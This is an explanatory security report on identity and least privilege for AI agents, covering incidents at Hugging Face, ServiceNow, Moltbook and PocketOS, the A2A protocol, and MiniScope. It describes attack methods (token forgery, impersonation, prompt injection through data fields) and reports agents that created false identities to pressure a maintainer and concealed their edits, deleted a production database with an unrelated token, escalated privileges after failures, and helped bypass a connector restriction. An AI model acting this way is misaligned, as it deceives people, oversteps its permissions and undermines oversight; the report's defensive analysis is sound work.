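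On other points, Hugging Face reports a wider compromise than OpenAI does. It describes the agents' software on eleven nodes, whereas OpenAI confirms full control of "at least one" production node. OpenAI also says the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a powerful pod in another. This is a narrower claim than Delinea's statement that the agents reached most of the clusters. The companies may be using different standards of proof. OpenAI adds that the agents used their access through the connector only to list the cluster's contents, but this limited use doesn't reduce the rights they had.

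### What the agents could not do

According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmarks. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its published software was clean. The agents read the internal database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it or copied it in bulk.

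Several limits held even when the agents had valid credentials. Delinea lists the main ones from the timeline:

- The node's cloud permissions blocked every request that would have changed something. The agents had sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an action is allowed without carrying it out.
- Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys.
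- The main production database was unreachable, because it accepted only private connections from approved addresses.

The agents came closer to doing damage in the code repositories. They had a stolen credential that could change some private repositories, and on 13 July they used it to modify one and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. OpenAI says this also triggered an automated process that contacted an outside address. Someone closed the pull request and deleted its branch before anything reached production. Hugging Face says rules on what its build system may execute stopped malicious changes to the build scripts. Login checks could not have stopped those changes, because the credential gave the agents write access.

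### Matching the remedies to the steps

Hugging Face fixed the two flaws that let the agents in and added stricter rules on which pods a cluster will start. These changes would have stopped the initial entry and the takeover of the node. The company's other main remedies concern credentials.

| Remedy | Step it would have stopped or limited |
|---|---|
| Block pods from the metadata service | Becoming the node, and requesting the storage driver's tokens by that route |
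| Replace stored keys with workload identities, which the platform gives a program on evidence of where it runs | Reusing long-lived keys found in a pod's settings |
| Give the connector one credential per cluster | Moving from one compromised cluster to the others |
| Check where credentials are used from | Using the node's credentials from outside, and many of the VPN enrolments |
| Replace all passwords, tokens, VPN keys and signing keys | Further use of stolen copies, but none of the original thefts |

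The last remedy, by far the broadest, was to replace credentials even on clusters that the agents had never accessed. Hugging Face had good reason to do this, because the agents had disguised the data they took out, which made it hard to tell which credentials were stolen. The first automated scan of that traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets that later decoding recovered.

If the replacement signing key is stored where the old one was, another intruder with the same access can read it. trackr.live recommends keeping the key in a separate service that checks the issuer, subject, audience and lifetime of each proposed token before signing. Protected hardware alone would prevent copying but not misuse. The separate service delays every new token, and no tokens can be issued if it fails, but these drawbacks seem reasonable because the key can be used to sign tokens in any user's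 name.

### Was any authentication control defeated?

Delinea's central claim is that none of the steps in this chain required "defeating an authentication control". It counts twelve steps and describes ten as reads, but labels only four that way. The others include running code, using stolen credentials and minting tokens. Delinea sells credential management products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize this, but the claim still deserves a serious answer.

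Hugging Face's cluster correctly recognised the node's credentials, and its services correctly verified the signatures on forged tokens. The published accounts do not describe agents guessing a password or getting Hugging Face's servers to accept an invalid signature. On OpenAI's package server, by contrast, the issuer's signature check failed outright on 26 June.

Authentication is meant to establish who is calling, but each time it misidentified the caller. The cluster accepted an agent as a node, the VPN accepted the agents' server as a build machine, and other services accepted the agents as whomever the forged tokens named. Once the agents had the signing key, they could defeat the control by passing its check, so they didn't have to break it.

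The claim also doesn't cover authorization, where many of the worst mistakes were. A storage driver could create pods across a cluster, and a connector had administrator rights everywhere. trackr.live warns against reading "no exploit" as "no privilege escalation". That seems right, since the agents gained rights at nearly every step, whether or not they exploited a new flaw.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures in response to the incident, namely least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Least privilege would have helped at almost every stage. Shorter lifetimes would have helped with the database password and copied keys, but much less with the cluster's tokens or the forged ones, because the agents could request or sign new tokens whenever the old ones expired.

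## ServiceNow and Moltbook: impersonating users and other agents

The agents that broke into OpenAI's package server and Hugging Face had to steal keys or exploit a faulty issuer before they could act under other names. Impersonation was much easier on ServiceNow's business platform and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On ServiceNow, an outsider could impersonate a user with only that person's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. On Moltbook, anyone could read the tokens of about 1.5 million agents. Security researchers found both weaknesses, so this section mostly describes what an impostor could have done.

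### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and handle staff requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot must identify both the program sending the message and the employee who wrote it. A fixed secret, like a password, can identify the program. ServiceNow identifies the employee through account linking, which matches a person on the outside platform to a ServiceNow account. The chatbot then acts with that account's rights.

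ServiceNow later added connections of this kind so that outside AI agents could work with its own. AppOmni, a company that sells security software for business applications, found two faults in them and named the combination BodySnatcher. The connections used the same fixed secret in every customer's system. They also linked accounts by email address alone, without a second proof such as a code from the user's phone. Someone who knew the secret could contact any customer's system where these connections were active and give an administrator's email address. ServiceNow would then treat the rest of the conversation as the administrator's.

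The secret was only meant to show that a message came through an approved connection. ServiceNow also let whoever presented the secret name the user, which gave it much of the power of a signing key. A separate secret for each customer would have limited a leak to that customer, but the thief could still have impersonated any of that customer's users.

### From a borrowed name to a new administrator

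An attacker could achieve fairly little through impersonation alone. They could write to a customer's support staff in an administrator's name and ask for a favour, but the replies went to a fixed address that the attacker didn't control. AppOmni rated the risk at this stage as small.

The impersonation flaw became serious because an attacker could use it to run AI agents. ServiceNow's dedicated interface for outside agents required a login, but the chatbot's interface did not, and both passed requests to the same internal system. An attacker could therefore start an agent through the chatbot. According to AppOmni, this worked for any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the customer had never made the agent available in a chat.

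One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records in tables, so this agent could create administrators. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello demonstrated the attack by impersonating an administrator and telling the agent to create a user with the administrator role. He then set a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

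The resulting account was a valid credential that no longer depended on the shared secret or the borrowed email address, so replacing the secret would not have removed it.

ServiceNow had set the agent to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see these questions because the agent's replies went elsewhere, but he could predict them, so he sent a message telling the agent to proceed, and the agent accepted it. This approval came over the same connection and under the same impersonated identity as the original request, so it was no evidence that an administrator had agreed. A prompt on the real administrator's registered phone would have been a much better check.

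### The fix, and whether anyone abused the flaw

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts a week later. It replaced the secret and removed the example agent. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's public entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws, appeared on 12 January and lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

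ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The catalogue entry includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which also lists no exploitation, but CISA made it only two days after the entry appeared. Abuse would also have been hard to recognise, because ServiceNow processed the attacker's requests under the impersonated user's identity. An investigator might have seen one administrator creating another, which is routine.

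The two changes stopped the attack that AppOmni demonstrated but were fairly narrow. AppOmni does not say whether each customer now has its own secret. If ServiceNow replaced one secret shared by all customers with another, the next leak would again affect every customer. Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one that ServiceNow removed.

AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity when linking accounts, which would have stopped the impersonation. It also explains that forcing users to log in through their company's own system would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told the agent to switch direct login back on or to create an interface that needed no login. MITRE classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That fits the agent, which had no need to write to every table, but it doesn't describe the mistake of accepting an email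 address as proof of identity.

### Moltbook: an agent is whoever has its token

Moltbook lets AI agents post, comment, vote and build a reputation score called karma. It went viral at the end of January 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written any of the code and that AI had built the site from his design.

*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers found a database key in the code of Moltbook's web pages within minutes of browsing the site. Supabase, the database service, designs such keys to be public and uses separate rules to determine which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

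The database held a readable API token for every registered agent. Anyone who copied this bearer token could post as the agent, because Moltbook required nothing else. It did not check which model was running, where it was running or whether the owner had approved the post. Each agent's record also contained the token for claiming ownership of the agent and the code used in its registration. An owner trying to prove a prior right to the account might therefore have had little evidence that a thief did not also have.

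An impostor could use these tokens to post and send messages as any agent on the site, including the ones with the most karma. The database also exposed 4,060 private conversations. In some of them, agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak also exposed accounts at an unrelated company.

An attacker could do even more by writing to the database directly, without using any agent's token. Wiz confirmed this by editing an existing post. Thousands of agents read Moltbook posts, and any of them might follow instructions that an attacker had inserted into a post by a well-regarded account. Impersonation on a network of agents could therefore do more harm than a fake celebrity account, which can only mislead people.

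### Agents that may not have been agents

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Anyone could use a simple program to register as many agents as they liked. People could also post as "agents" by sending an ordinary web request.

Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The ratio supports his claim about fleets, but it doesn't show how many posts came from AI models rather than people or simple scripts, and Moltbook had no way to find out. The site issued a working identity to anyone who asked, so an impostor could post under a new name without stealing an existing identity.

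Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site closed the last exposed table a little over three hours later. Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes because the researchers kept finding more openings. Their timeline covers access to the database but does not include replacing the tokens. Anyone who had already copied tokens could have kept using them until Moltbook replaced them. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same weakness independently, so quite possibly others did too.

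Better token security would have solved only part of the problem. Moltbook could have stored a one-way hash of each token, which can be used to check the token but not to reconstruct it, or tied each token to a key on the agent's own machine. Either method would have protected the tokens from someone who could only read the database. But a visitor who could also write to it might have replaced the stored hash or public key with their own.

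### What an Agent Card asserts

ServiceNow and Moltbook each invented their own way of identifying agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an attempt at a common way to identify agents from different organisations. Google created it and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, and version 1.0 appeared in March 2026.

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address. The card must include the agent's name, a description, its skills and the addresses where other agents can reach it, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. A signature is optional, and so is a statement of how callers must log in.

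The card is a self-description, like a business card that anyone can print with any name and job title. The calling agent's credential is separate from the card. Red Hat (2025) explains that the caller obtains its credential outside A2A and sends it in the header of each web request. The agents' messages do not establish who is calling, and the card must not contain the credentials that callers use.

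Many published agent cards do not follow the A2A format. Lane (2026) reports this in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, based on building a directory of cards for APIs.io, a catalogue of online services. So a client that finds a file at the standard address can't assume that it describes a working A2A agent.

### What signing the card adds

The card gives the address where a client should send its work, so someone who can alter the card can redirect the client. According to the documentation for AG2, a software framework for agents, a false card can also remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forger copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The client would then send its requests, and perhaps its credentials, to the forger.

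A signature lets the client detect such changes. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, and then signs it. Without the standard form, two files with the same content could differ, so the client also converts the card to that form before checking the signature. An encrypted web connection protects the card only while it travels from one server, but the client can still check the signature after saving the card or receiving it from a directory.

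However, a forger can also make a key and sign the altered card with it, producing a mathematically valid signature. Ghumare's example of a signed card includes the web address of the public key, which is convenient but would be dangerous if the client trusted any address listed there. The client has to know in advance which keys or publishers it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator also has to choose permitted algorithms and decide what happens when somebody revokes a key. Since A2A does not require signatures, a forger could also remove the signature and fool any client that accepts unsigned cards.

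Even when a card carries a correct signature from the expected publisher, Ghumare recommends deciding separately whether to give that organisation work. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, makes the same distinction about its own product in the post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The product wraps an agent's card in a signed "badge" that other organisations can verify. The badge shows where the card came from, but each organisation has to decide whether it trusts the issuer.

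### Two agents and one boardroom

Suppose Dana's scheduling agent contacts a booking agent that manages her company's meeting rooms. The scheduling agent checks the signature on the booking agent's card against a key it already trusts. It then sends a request with a valid token that names Dana as the subject and the scheduling agent as the acting party. Once the booking agent verifies the token, each agent has good evidence of the other's identity.

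The request reads, "Dana needs the boardroom on Tuesday at ten. Please make it available." The finance team has already reserved the room. The booking agent could cancel that reservation, but the identity checks do not establish whether it should, even though the token is genuine. Dana may have no right to cancel another team's meeting. If she is the office manager, she may have that right but have allowed her agent only to make new reservations. Or she may have allowed cancellations in general but wanted the room this time only if it was free.

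The A2A specification requires the booking agent to check whether the caller may perform each operation, but leaves the rules to the agent's developer. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an earlier guide to the protocol, suggests granting access to each skill separately. The company could then let Dana's agent use the "reserve" skill but not the "cancel" skill.

Such a rule is hard to apply because an A2A message has no field that names the requested skill. The booking agent has to infer the skill from ordinary language, and "make it available" could mean cancelling finance's meeting or asking finance to move. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, so callers could not use it to grant themselves permissions. If the scheduling agent declared "reserve", the booking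 agent would have to refuse to cancel anything, but declaring "cancel" would not give the scheduling agent a right it lacked.

### What an approval covers

Version 1.0 of A2A lets the booking agent pause the task and ask for authorization. Dana's agent can pass the request to her, and she can approve the cancellation. AGNTCY points out that the pause itself does not permit anything. Under the current draft of the specification, an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. If the scheduling agent then asks for the boardroom on Thursday too, the booking agent needs a new decision, unless its developers or the credential's issuer have defined the first approval more broadly.

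| Matter to settle | What A2A provides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the card is genuine | An optional signature and exact rules for checking it | Which keys to trust, and whether to accept unsigned cards |
| Who is calling | A place in the card to list accepted login methods | How the caller gets its credential |
| Whether the caller may do this | A requirement to check every operation | The rules, and how to identify the operation |
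| What an approval permits | A way to pause and request one | Its scope, duration and revocation |

AGNTCY has sketched a signed token that would fill the last gap, but does not issue it yet. In the boardroom example, the token would name Dana, the two agents and the task, permit one action on one resource, and expire soon afterwards. Dana's original goal of finding time for a meeting would still be written in ordinary prose, which a server cannot reliably compare with a request. Only a person or another model could judge whether the cancellation made sense, even if the token permitted it.

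Leaving all this open is defensible, because a hospital and a games company need different rules, and a protocol that fixed them would probably suit neither. But developers may assume that a signed card and a valid token are enough. A2A also lets agents pass work and approval requests through several other agents, so one developer's loose rules can affect people who never dealt with that developer's agent.

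ServiceNow's agents are a real example of correct identities combined with bad authorization. In separate research that CyberScoop describes, AppOmni used an account with few rights to put instructions in a data field. An agent working for a more privileged user later read the field and recruited more powerful agents to carry out the instructions. This was a confused deputy attack involving several agents, and it required no impersonation. ServiceNow's default settings had put the agents in teams and let them discover one another. The company said this was intentional, and it clarified its documentation.

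### Invented people

Even well-designed credentials and permissions would not have prevented an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The agent needed a human maintainer to approve its change, so it researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code.

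The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The agent was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a test of hacking ability. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, it counted 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and an error in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Because the conditions were unusual, the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would do this, but it shows that an agent can try it without being told to deceive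 anyone.

The agent did not need to forge a token to do any of this. An account on such a site shows that the same account holder has returned, but not that the holder is human or that two accounts belong to different people. Even if GitHub had checked every login perfectly, the maintainer would still have seen several apparent strangers supporting the same change. Some of the accounts remained after the run that created them ended. The agent left public instructions for using them, and later agents found and reused the accounts.

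The project's permissions stopped the agent from approving its own change, so it had to persuade somebody who could. Least privilege often has this effect, because an agent that lacks a permission may turn to a person who has it. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human would make it harder to invent supporters, but it would also exclude contributors with good reasons to stay anonymous. It would not stop a single, openly identified agent from giving the maintainer a persuasive but false account of what the code did. Catching the falsehood depends on somebody examining the code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

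## PocketOS: what least privilege would have changed

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a valid token in a file and sent one request with it. Because the agent did not forge a token or impersonate anyone, the case is a fairly clean test of least privilege.

### One request to Railway

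PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account of the deletion. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent sent it to Railway with a single "volumeDelete" request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

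The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, explaining that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer.

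Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action. The rule the agent quoted was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes. But Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on the confession. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to come from the token system and the services that accept tokens.

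### What the token permitted

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer scoped tokens and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of token. An account token, the kind the agent found, reaches everything in a user's account. A workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or one environment within it. The fourth kind lets outside applications act for a user with permissions the user has approved. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

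Abdelwahab seems right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. PocketOS wanted to manage web domains, presumably for services its customers used, so it would have needed a token for production. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens by the environment they work in, not the actions they permit, so a production token might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane's complaint that he couldn't limit the token by operation is the stronger part of his case. Other hosts allow such limits. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* describes a separate permission for deleting managed databases, which a customer can leave out of a token.

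### Five limits on one credential

An issuer can narrow a credential along five dimensions. It can limit the actions the credential permits, the resources it applies to, the environment where it works, its lifetime and the number of times anyone can use it. Crane does not describe the agent's task in detail, so suppose it was to correct a wrong database password in the settings of the staging booking service. A credential for that task might contain these limits, with invented field names:

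```
{
  "agent": "coding-agent-3",
  "actions": ["settings.read", "settings.update", "service.restart"],
  "resource": "booking-service",
  "environment": "staging",
  "lifetime_minutes": 5,
  "max_uses": 10
}
```

| Dimension | Token the agent found | Token for the task | Would this limit have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Anything the account can do | Read and change settings, restart | Yes |
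| Resource | Everything in the account | One service | Yes, since the volume is a separate resource |
| Environment | All of them | Staging | Yes, if the volume belonged only to production |
| Lifetime | Long | Five minutes | No, if the agent acted within that time |
| Uses | No limit reported | Ten | No, because one request was enough |

How well the environment limit would have worked depends on how well PocketOS had separated staging storage from production storage. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If they did, Railway's server might have allowed the deletion as a staging request. A limit on uses also needs a server that counts them, because checking a token's signature doesn't show how often it has been used.

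However, even a perfect task credential would not have prevented the deletion while the domain token remained in the file. Least privilege has to cover every credential an agent can reach, including those people created for other purposes. The five limits would have affected the domain token differently. An environment limit would not have helped, because the token was probably meant for production. Permission only to add and remove domains would have stopped the deletion. A short lifetime probably would have too, because the token would have expired before the agent found it.

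The simplest protection is to keep unneeded credentials away from the agent. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. It reports that companies typically give agents a fixed set of credentials covering every tool they might need. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that was given more access than it needed. Its instructions pointed it to a file for one access token, but the file also contained production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. NordLayer, the security company whose monitoring product observed this, did not name the customer.

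### Making a deletion reversible

Railway's main fix was to delay deletions rather than change the token. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting, so that customers could change their minds, but its API did not. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now waits too. The company also delays deleting backups.

Delaying deletion can help where least privilege does not. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had a legitimate reason to delete a volume reported deleting the wrong one on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A token that permitted volume deletion would have allowed the same mistake unless someone had restricted it to the right volume in advance.

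But a delay doesn't protect against an agent that copies data, because nobody can undo a disclosure. It also helps with a deletion only if somebody notices in time. Crane wants services to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even though the agent had the account token, as long as the agent could not read the owner's messages.

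### Counting unused minutes

Shorter lifetimes reduce the number of tokens that still work after their tasks end. If an agent finishes a task in two minutes but its token lasts for sixty, the token stays valid for 58 minutes longer than needed. More generally, if there are *N* runs a day, and each takes *d* minutes and receives a token lasting *L* minutes, the tokens stay valid for a total of *N*(*L* − *d*)/60 hours a day longer than needed.

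| Token lifetime | Unused time per run | Unused time per day, for 1,000 runs | Average number of unused but valid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 58 minutes | About 967 hours | About 40 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 hours | About 2 |

The last column is the daily total divided by 24. With the longer lifetime, a thief who had all the tokens at a random moment would find about forty leftover tokens that still worked, and with the shorter one, two.

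These figures don't account for what the tokens permit. Forty tokens that can only read test logs are less dangerous than one that can delete an account. They are also calculated for two-minute tasks, but some real tasks would outlast a five-minute token and need a new one partway through. As at Hugging Face, a short lifetime offers little protection against an agent that can keep obtaining new tokens.

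### From a leaked secret to a key vault in five minutes

An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026 is a harder test for short credential lifetimes. An attacker's agent searched public code on GitHub, found a client secret, which an application uses like a password, and signed in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, which companies use to store passwords and keys. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

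Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that another intrusion took nearly three hours to go from choosing targets to privileged access. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) links the five-minute case to ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated attacks, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

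At this speed, a five-minute token stolen from a working agent could still be very useful to a thief. But a credential's lifetime starts when the issuer creates it. The secret on GitHub still worked when the agent found it, whereas a five-minute credential would almost certainly have expired by then. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. In a separate GitGuardian test, an agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a simulated code repository. One of the eight had been deleted in the next version of the code, but the agent recovered it from the earlier version, which the repository had kept.

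The short lifetime also has to apply to the credential used to obtain tokens. An application that signs in with a client secret normally receives a short-lived token, but anyone who still has the secret can use it to get another. Microsoft recommends replacing such secrets with managed identities, its form of workload identity, so that developers have no secret to publish by accident.

Infobae adds that an attacker's reach depends on the compromised application's permissions. If the application had no need to read the vault, removing that permission would have prevented the theft, however fast the attack was. If it needed only a few of the stored secrets, restricting its access to those would have limited the loss.

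### MiniScope calculates the smallest permissions

All of this assumes that somebody knows which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) presents a system that calculates them. It works with OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password. An OAuth service divides access into scopes, and each scope permits a set of methods, which are operations such as reading an email.

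MiniScope first collects each service's scopes and methods from its public documentation. If every method in one scope also appears in another, MiniScope places the first scope below the second in a hierarchy. Scope names do not reliably show this order. In Google Calendar, the scopes for reading public events and for reading one's own events each permit more methods than the scope whose name suggests it covers all events. For 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorize the method, so choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately does not always give the best combination.

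When a user makes a request, the agent submits a list of the methods it plans to call. MiniScope then grants a set of scopes in which at least one scope permits each planned call. To choose among the sets that meet this condition, it counts the methods each scope permits and picks the set with the smallest sum of these counts.

This sum counts a method twice if two chosen scopes permit it, so the set with the lowest sum does not always permit the fewest methods. Suppose a plan needs methods 5 and 6. Scope A permits methods 1 to 5, scope B permits 1 to 4 and 6, and scope C permits 1 to 7. A and B together permit only six different methods, but their sum is 10. MiniScope would choose C, which permits seven methods and has a sum of 7. Zhu and colleagues allow developers to use another measure. But *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a single smallest set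 may not exist. If one sufficient set permits sending email and another permits editing a calendar, neither contains the other, and somebody has to decide which is less dangerous.

After the calculation, MiniScope asks the user to approve any new permission, either once, for the session, or permanently. It gives the agent a session token and checks every call against the approved permissions. It attaches the user's real credential only to calls that pass, and the agent never sees that credential.

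### What the MiniScope tests found

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, each with 32 to 247 methods. A language model wrote the user requests, which ranged from single calls to tasks across several applications. They also asked five language models to choose the smallest scopes for the same plans. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. On average, the models' choices permitted 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the type of task. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

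They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised functions needed. Six connectors requested too much.

| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
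| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had permission to change and delete items, although their interface only let users read them. This is probably the most useful result, because it concerns products in use at the time. The comparison with language models is less informative, because it measured the models against MiniScope's own answers and newer models have since replaced them.

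MiniScope would have only partly helped PocketOS. It finds the smallest set of permissions the agent's plan needs, even if the plan goes beyond the user's request. If the plan had included deleting a volume, MiniScope would have asked for permission to delete volumes, and Crane would have had to notice and refuse. The permission also covers a type of call rather than its details, so if he had approved a deletion in staging, MiniScope alone would not have stopped the agent from naming a production volume. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest checking the details of each call as an extension.

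### How much privilege agents use and receive

Studies from 2026 suggest that excess permission is common, though they measure different things. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced *ToolPrivBench*, a test in which agents choose between a powerful tool and a weaker one that is enough for the task. Agents often chose the powerful tool, and did so more often after the weaker one had temporarily failed. Instructions to prefer lower privileges helped only a little after such failures, while additional training helped substantially. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites results from 544 scenarios, in which six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

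This resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle and looked for a more powerful credential. It also means that blocking an agent may make it more likely to seek other permissions, which is dangerous if it can access a broad token.

*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and classified 6,590 of them (just under 10%) as over-privileged. Some applications cannot request less access even if their developers want to. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that Zoom's calendar application could view, edit and delete events on all of a user's calendars, although it mainly needed details of upcoming video meetings. Google's scopes were too coarse to limit access to those details.

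### A new token around the connector

A narrow credential does little to limit access if its holder can create a broader one. NordLayer reported such a case in November 2026, according to TechRadar. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, a service for company documents. The assistant's official connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and did not appear to give access to those pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way to reach them, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

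The company's restriction applied only to the connector. Confluence accepted a new token that lacked this restriction, so anyone who could create a token could get around it. The employee may only have wanted convenience, and may well have been entitled to read the pages personally. But the company had apparently decided not to make them available to the assistant, and the new token undid that decision.

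Permission to create tokens therefore needs its own limits. If token *t* lets its holder create other tokens, the holder effectively has *P*(*t*) plus the permissions of every token it can create, directly or through other tokens. An agent that can read one page and create unrestricted tokens can in practice read everything. At Hugging Face, permission to request the storage driver's tokens had the same effect.

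A service can make token creation a separate permission that agents' credentials lack by default. If an agent needs new tokens, a broker can set what each one permits. The company also has to limit employees' ability to create tokens for their assistants, or make the document service enforce the same rules on every route. Either measure inconveniences people who use personal tokens in legitimate scripts. NordLayer's advice to provide approved routes as well as restrictions seems sensible, because the employee looked for a workaround only after the official route had failed.

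### What least privilege costs

Tight permissions sometimes block legitimate work. When language models chose permissions for Outlook tasks that needed several calls, they often left out some that the tasks required. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a least-privilege system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops. The evidence for coding agents is particularly thin. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test cannot also change the system that publishes the software. But it acknowledges that nobody has tested how well existing runtime policy checks work in software repositories, where documents often contain genuine commands.

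Asking a person to approve each exception creates approval fatigue. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed only a quarter as many confirmations from one simulated user as a system that asked about every method separately. It would still interrupt users for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, but a dangerous request arrives among many that they are used to approving.

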